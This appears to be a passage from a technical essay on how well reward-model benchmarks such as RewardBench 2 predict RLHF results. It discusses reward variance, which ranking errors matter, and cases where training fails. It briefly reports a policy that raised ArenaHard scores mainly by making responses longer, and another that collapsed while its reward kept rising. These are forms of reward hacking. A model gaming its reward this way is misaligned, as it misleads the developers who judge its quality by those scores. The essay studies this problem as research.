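| Tulu, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

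The nine reward models that best matched the policy gave nearly the same PPO results, although their test scores differed by up to 19 points. One that scored 49.8 on the test gave a slightly better policy than one that scored 68.7. The test could identify reward models bad enough to do damage, but it couldn't identify the best of the acceptable ones. The reported results also come from the best checkpoint in each reward model's runs, which would hide any decline later in training and may make the reward models look more alike than they were.

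The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest scores both on the test and with best-of-16, but they hardly improved the Tulu policy when used in PPO. Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from the same Llama base model, so this failure occurred with only a fairly small difference in ancestry. The gap remained with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Across all 17 runs, the correlation between the *RewardBench 2* score and the PPO result is about 0.72. Without the three reward models trained on flipped preferences, it is about −0.72. Neither figure is a good estimate of the test's value, because the first depends on a few very bad reward models and the second on the mismatched ones. Mathur and colleagues found the same sensitivity to outliers in machine translation. A correlation that includes deliberately broken reward models is of little use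 to a developer choosing between two plausible ones.

*RewardBench 2* recommends that developers apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model. This advice fits the paper's results, but in the trial by Frick and colleagues, sharing a model family with the policy was neither necessary nor sufficient for a reward model to improve it. InternLM2-7B-Reward, which comes from a different family than the Llama policy, produced the third-best result, while the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B brought no improvement.

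### Order and distance

The way each method uses the scores may explain part of this conflict. Best-of-N depends only on which response scored highest, and Frick and colleagues' version of DPO used only the order of the 16 responses. PPO also uses the size of the differences between scores, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows why the size matters. Its central quantity is reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among the policy's own responses to a prompt:

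$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

Suppose a policy gives three responses equally often. One reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, in the correct order. Another scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, with the last two in the wrong order. The first model's accuracy is 100% and the second's is 67%, but the variances of their scores are about 0.00007 and 0.13. When all the scores are nearly equal, policy gradient methods such as PPO have almost no basis for making one response more likely than another.

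The paper proves that as the variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. In the example, the perfectly accurate reward model has a variance 1,900 times lower, so its minimum time is about 12 times longer. The proof covers both the true reward and the reward model's own scores, so slow training also delays improvement in the true reward.

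Multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold without making the reward model any more useful. Developers usually correct for this by normalising the scores. The variance then reflects how far apart a reward model places one policy's responses compared with the rest of its scores. A reward model that gives very different scores to strong and weak generators, but almost the same score to everything a particular policy writes, might do well on a cross-model test and still train that policy poorly.

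The paper also proves that a reward model can induce high variance for one policy and low variance for another. This could be why the Llama-based reward models improved Tulu so little, although exam results alone can't show whether Tulu was learning slowly or learning the wrong things. The proofs about comparing reward models assume a simplified policy and exact gradients. Experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters agreed with the theory, and in some of them, training on a reward model with higher variance gave better results than training directly on the true reward.

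High variance doesn't guarantee quality, since a reward model that scores bad responses far above good ones also has it. But a developer can easily check variance without gold labels by sampling a few responses to each training prompt from the current policy, scoring them and looking at the spread.

### Errors that do no harm

Pairwise accuracy also counts every error equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied which errors hold back policy gradient training in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Suppose the policy's responses have an average reward of 0.3 at the start. If the reward model gives 0.2 to a response that deserves 0.1, this does little harm, because training still generally makes responses with below-average scores less likely. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes also have little effect.

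Some reward model errors even help training. For example, a mediocre response might deserve a score of 0.5, and a much rarer, excellent one 0.9. With perfectly accurate scores, training can settle on the mediocre response for a long time because it is common and better than average. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response 0.1, the policy moves away from it and may find the excellent one sooner.

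Shang and colleagues adjusted ranking accuracy for how harmful each error would be. The adjusted measures usually predicted RLHF results better than plain accuracy across policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, though the correlation was sometimes weak. Their theory covers only one prompt and a simple kind of policy, but it gives a reason to sample test responses from the policy that will be trained, because the same error can be harmless for one policy and damaging for another. Wen and colleagues' weak result for on-policy responses doesn't rule this out, since they measured plain accuracy, which ignores how likely each response is.

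### Failures that appear only in training

Two reward models can score similarly on several tests and still lead to opposite results in training. *R-Align* (2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two language models that write out a judgment before choosing between responses. They had similar scores on *RewardBench 2*, the human-preference half of PPE and a third test. *R-Align* then used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same settings. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on exams in general knowledge, science, code and instruction following. This is only one comparison, and Qwen3-14B may have had an advantage because it belongs to the same model family as the policy.

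*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares the results of training a policy with reward models of different sizes. The 7-billion-parameter reward model raised ArenaHard scores largely by making responses longer, while response lengths stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one. The larger reward model also gave about 3% higher accuracy on a competition mathematics exam, but the difference on code was less than 1%. RewardBench scores were broadly related to reward model quality, but a higher score did not always lead to a better ArenaHard result.

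A developer can use accuracy on new pairs to discard the clearly bad candidates and then do short training runs with the two or three that remain. Three runs would take about 2,300 GPU-hours if each used as much compute as those in *RewardBench 2*. Reward curves alone are not enough to choose between the candidates, since reward rose in both of the *R-Align* runs. The developer also needs exam results or new gold labels on responses from several checkpoints, including late ones.
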